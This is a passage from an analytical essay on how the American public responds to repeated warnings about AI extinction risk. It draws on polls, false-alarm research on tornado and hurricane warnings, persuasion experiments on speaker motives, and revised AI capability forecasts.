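AP-NORC's October poll found that 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Republicans evidently still had reservations after the president's remark. However, people can want slower development because of jobs or data centres rather than extinction risk, and most Republicans already thought AI was developing too fast before September.

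In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Strong feelings were mostly negative a month after the warnings, as in earlier surveys with different wording. Neither poll included the extinction question that YouGov had repeated since 2023, so they cannot show whether concern among liberals stayed near 61% or fell after news coverage shifted to other topics. A decline would not be surprising, since extinction concern had fallen after 2023 despite further warnings.

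Trump's softer statements could provide a better test of his influence than his original remark, because Republicans who had adopted his "hoax" view should have moved at least partly back when he softened it. Ipsos finished its interviews on 13 October, nine days after he announced the task force but several weeks before his comment about guardrails. No pollster appears to have asked Republicans about extinction again after that comment.

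## Whether repeated warnings have gained or lost credibility

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were discussing human extinction in public, and the president was responding to them. Fourteen years earlier, tabloids had joked about a centre for Terminator studies. People who want governments to act on the risk disagree about whether it has helped them that talking about it has become normal. A familiar claim is easier to make, but it may become less convincing when the disaster doesn't come or when listeners ask what the speakers have to gain.

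### What a familiar claim allows

People who think their view is unpopular tend not to voice it, and others then take the silence as a sign that nobody holds it. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann named this the spiral of silence in 1974. Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies of it in 2018 and found a correlation of about 0.10 between how much support people saw for their opinion and how willing they were to express it, so the effect seems to be real but small. In 2016 Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim found that students who underestimated how many others shared their concern about climate change were less willing to discuss it, partly because they expected to seem less competent.

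If the same applies to AI extinction, each prominent person who raises the risk makes it slightly easier for the next person to do so. In the Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys, the share of respondents who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in a later survey. The increase could reflect less embarrassment about naming AI, more belief in the risk, or more news coverage of AI.

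Ridicule probably matters more to officials, whose careers depend on seeming sensible. The "giggle factor" held back the search for dangerous asteroids for years, and a civil servant who proposed planning for uncontrollable AI in 2012 would probably have been laughed at too. By November 2023, twenty-eight governments could sign a declaration about catastrophic harm from AI. By then most Britons wanted contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, so a minister who drew them up would have had public support.

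But being able to act without ridicule doesn't oblige officials to do so. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely decide the policy, and they expect the technology lobby to win in that situation. Normalization did not stop Trump from revoking Biden's safety order in January 2025, when more than a third of Americans were concerned about extinction.

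### False alarms

The false alarm effect is a weaker response to warnings because earlier ones proved false. Tornado warnings are a good test of it because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared the casualties of tornadoes up to 2004 with each area's false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer notice, so forecasters could not save lives just by warning more readily.

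Casualties are an indirect measure, because they don't show who heard a warning or how people responded. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report telephone interviews with 804 people, all within a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter. For a county whose ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing changed by a factor of

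$$e^{-0.049 \times 10} \approx 0.61$$

If those odds were even in one county, so that half of these people sheltered, about 38% would shelter in the other.

Residents knew little about their county's false alarm record. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although most areas had ratios above 50%. These ratings did not predict whether people took action. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who haven't noticed them, so something else about those counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution, and their response rate averaged only 11%.

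Two other surveys had conflicting results on perceived false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between actual false alarm ratios and protective action in the southeastern United States, but people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports that perceived false alarms made people in Japan less likely to evacuate.

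| Research | Data | Higher actual false alarm ratio | More false alarms in people's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes up to 2004 | More deaths and injuries | – |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people after 17 tornado events | Less protective action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 people in the southeastern US | No clear difference | More protective action |
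| *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* | 997 people in Kyushu, Japan | – | Less evacuation |

Evacuation orders demand much more of people than tornado warnings do. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter organised within two weeks of the second storm. Of the South Carolina residents interviewed, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran. The first false alarm evidently did not keep most people at home, though Fran was the stronger storm and even more people might have left without the earlier false alarm. Of the 21% who said they would stay for the next hurricane, 81% had already stayed for both storms, and only a few gave failed forecasts as their reason.

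About 6–8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Dow concluded that officials had lost credibility, although the survey had no measure from before the storms. People can apparently keep taking a danger seriously after they stop relying on the person who warns them about it. South Carolina residents could follow the storm on television and judge for themselves, but voters have no comparable way to check a warning about AI.

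Whether an error damages credibility may depend on how people explain it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, while 35% described a warning without good cause, in some cases a lie. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) argue in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that false alarms generally don't make people respond less if they understand the basis for the warning. They wrote after hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, had evacuated for large swells that did limited damage, and they attribute much of the irritation with such warnings to distrust of institutions rather than to fatigue.

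### Warnings with and without a date

A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and some tornado warnings come true. A warning that AI could one day end humanity never expires, so quiet years cannot prove it false. It also cannot earn trust by coming true, because nobody would be left to be impressed. How much a quiet period should reduce belief depends on how soon the speaker expected trouble. If $p_0$ is a listener's initial confidence in the warning, and $S$ is the chance that nothing would have happened yet even if the warning were right, the listener's confidence should now be

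$$p_t = \frac{p_0 S}{p_0 S + (1 - p_0)}$$

Suppose someone is 50% confident in a warning that gives a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade. If the warning is right, the chance of three quiet years, $S$, is about 0.97, so after three such years confidence should fall only to 49%. If the warning had instead given a 90% chance of disaster within three years, $S$ would be 0.1 and confidence should fall to 9%.

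*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper on volcanoes, argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting an alert as a raised level of risk, as fire-danger ratings do. Coxon's statement that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade is a claim about risk, but many people will remember it as a prediction for 2030. The volcano paper also notes that failing to warn can do lasting damage to trust. The failure to warn before the Nevado del Ruiz eruption in Colombia led to enduring criticism, whereas people later judged one Caribbean evacuation justified even though no eruption followed.

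"AI 2027" made dated forecasts that have since been revised in public. In its scenario, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they thought the figure was more like 75%. Meanwhile, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

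The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new evidence was the evaluation group METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

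These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, not whether it will kill anyone, and their milestones differ between updates. Readers who followed the reasoning would see forecasters responding to evidence, but those who saw only the headlines would see the date move later and then return to 2027, and might conclude that nobody knows. No pollster appears to have measured which impression is more common.

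If 2027 ends without such a system, critics will be able to quote a failed prediction, as Ehrlich's critics could with the famines he forecast for the 1970s. A deliberate slowdown would create another difficulty because, as Eaves and colleagues point out, successful precaution can look just like overreaction. Most Americans now remember the response to the year-2000 bug as an overreaction.

### What the speakers have to gain

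Critics have long said that AI companies profit from frightening people. One charge is that the warnings are hype, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers said in March 2023 that the pause letter fed AI hype. Another charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting this in October 2023, and Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of it two years later. Meta had its own interest in the debate, since it was giving its models away and stood to lose from strict rules on doing so.

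Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, tested how an elite cue's effect changes when the audience learns of a possible motive. In three experiments, about 5,000 American party supporters read about a policy, either privatising air traffic control or changing state taxes. Some read no party cue, and some learned that their own party supported the policy. Others learned of the party's support and also read that interested groups had lobbied the party or given its legislators money. The party's backing alone raised support for the policy by about 8 percentage points, but by only about 4 when people also read about the lobbying.

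The party cue weakened even when the lobbyists were natural allies of the party's supporters. In the third experiment, it was 12 points weaker among Republicans when companies had done the lobbying and 5 points weaker among Democrats when labour unions had. Yet people who read about the lobbying expected the policy to produce about as good results as people who saw only the party cue. They seem to have objected more to how the party had reached its position than to the policy itself. If this carries over to AI, accusing a company head of regulatory capture could reduce support for the rules he proposes without making people think AI is any safer.

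Robison repeated the tax experiment with 1,027 people in September 2020 and got a weaker result. The party cue raised support by 12 points on its own and by 10 when the lobbying was mentioned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He suggested that the presidential campaign had made people more eager to defend their side. If so, accusations about motives may matter less when party feeling is stronger. Across all four experiments, mentioning the lobbying still cut the party cue's effect roughly in half.

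Older research shows that speakers can overcome suspicion by arguing against the side they would be expected to take. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the powers of the courts from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that a speaker with a pro-business background seemed less biased, and persuaded more people, when he argued for protecting the environment. Adam Berinsky later tested corrections of the rumour that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels", and found that the most effective one came from a Republican, whose party stood to gain from the rumour.

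Company heads who warn about AI resemble the criminal who wants stronger courts only if listeners think the warning costs them something. The odds version of Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger})}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 15% chance that AI is gravely dangerous. The listener also thinks the head of an AI company has a 60% chance of warning the public if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. Hearing a warning should then raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 15% to 51%. If the listener instead thinks 40% of company heads would warn even without any danger, to gain hype or favourable regulation, the warning is weaker evidence, but it should still raise the estimate to 21% rather than lower it.

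Researchers who resign to issue a warning, as Hinton and Coxon did, have fewer conflicts of interest, because they give up a large salary and gain nothing from regulation that favours their old employer. Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown is harder to classify. It would hold back his own company, but a company near the front might also welcome a rule that kept others from overtaking it.

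The polls suggest that many people distrust AI companies but still believe their leaders are sincere. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of five countries in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Yet in *Politico*'s September 2026 poll, people were about twice as likely to call AI leaders' extinction warnings sincere as to call them marketing. These answers are compatible, because someone who considers a company reckless has an extra reason to believe its founder's warning.

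### Believing the warning and doing nothing

Repetition can also change how people feel about a danger without reducing their belief in it. *The illusory truth effect*, a review by Udry and Barber (2024), notes that repetition makes an act seem less unethical. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, published in 2022, Daniel Effron found that people judged wrongdoing, such as misconduct by a business, less harshly if they had already read the same description of it. They also felt less upset by it the second time, and repetition no longer softened their judgements when Effron told them to rely on reason instead of emotion.

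In 2023, Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Effron ran the experiment outside the laboratory. Over 15 days, they texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. At the end, participants rated the wrongdoing they had already read about as less unethical than new examples, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. Repetition also made invented cases seem truer. Nobody has reported the same experiment with warnings about AI, but a voter who hears every month that companies are gambling with human lives might likewise become more convinced and less outraged.

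Dire messages might even make people reject a problem. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that apocalyptic climate messages clash with the belief that the world is just. They had 97 students read an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. A second experiment, with 45 people, also found more scepticism after participants thought about a just world. These samples are very small for a finding that depends on differences between kinds of people.

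In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger study, which tested eleven climate interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The intervention designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12%, but people who saw it put less effort into a tedious task that funded tree planting. This suggests that alarm can spread a message without producing action that takes more effort. The study was not a replication of Feinberg and Willer's, because it used different material and did not focus on belief in a just world. For AI, Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised the average rating of the danger, so there is no sign of a general backfire.

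In The Argument's mid-2026 poll, more than four times as many voters called extinction from AI likely as put AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. The poll gives his view some support, because voters opposed banning automation in most industries but favoured bans in software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most exposure to AI.

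A single poll cannot show that repetition caused this gap. People can also care about AI without ranking it among their top two priorities, so the poll doesn't support the magazine's headline. Americans name nuclear war more often than any other threat as a likely cause of extinction, yet it rarely comes near the top of their political priorities either. People may normally give low priority to any catastrophe that hasn't begun.

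Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked extinction last, advise campaigners to talk about concrete harms instead. In addition to the test result, they argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

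All four authors work in advocacy or communication. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Their work gives them relevant expertise, but their conclusion also favours the kind of campaign they run. They accept that extinction is a risk and say that leading experts have sound arguments for this view.

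Their evidence that people paid attention is stronger than their evidence that people acted. Few people need to search for a claim they have just heard on the news. The message test measured which statements people found compelling. In the researchers' own focus groups, people rarely connected worries about their jobs to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The clearest support is the later, rapid rise in opposition to local data centres in 2026, though people's wider expectations of AI did not change.

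Campaigners who fear extinction also have two reasons to keep talking about it. First, worry about jobs leads people to support retraining or income guarantees, which would do nothing to control a dangerous AI system. Second, a group that is mainly concerned about extinction but talks about children because that message tests well invites suspicion of hidden motives. In Robison's experiments, this kind of suspicion weakened party cues.

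### Signs of lost credibility in the polls

If the warnings were losing credibility, concern about extinction should gradually fall even as new warnings appeared, and the share of people who were not at all concerned should grow. Concern should fall most steeply among those who had heard the most warnings. More people should also call the warnings exaggerated or dishonest.

The first two signs appeared in 2023 and 2024 and then went away. By April 2026, extinction concern had almost fully recovered, and the share of people who were not at all concerned had fallen back to about its original level. A false alarm effect should have grown with each year that passed without a disaster, so a loss of interest after the headlines of 2023 explains the dip better. However, AI's rapid progress could have hidden some lasting damage to the warnings' credibility if it raised concern by more than audience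 fatigue lowered it.

The evidence on people who had heard the most is mixed. In December 2024, those who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned than other people, whereas fatigue would have made them less concerned. Adults under 30 fit the fatigue account better. They were the most concerned age group in 2023, but the share who were concerned had fallen by more than half by March 2025 and had only partly recovered a year later.

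There is no long record of public trust in the people warning about AI. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly was the same in February 2026 as in August 2024, despite a year and a half of warnings and accusations. But confidence in a company's conduct is different from belief in its founder's warning, and *Politico*'s question about sincerity has been asked only once in published polling. Gallup has asked Americans for decades whether the news exaggerates global warming, and their answers have split by party. No pollster appears to have an equivalent series for AI. The gap between liberals and conservatives in September 2026 could therefore mean that conservatives had begun to distrust the people giving the warnings, or only that liberals had become more afraid.
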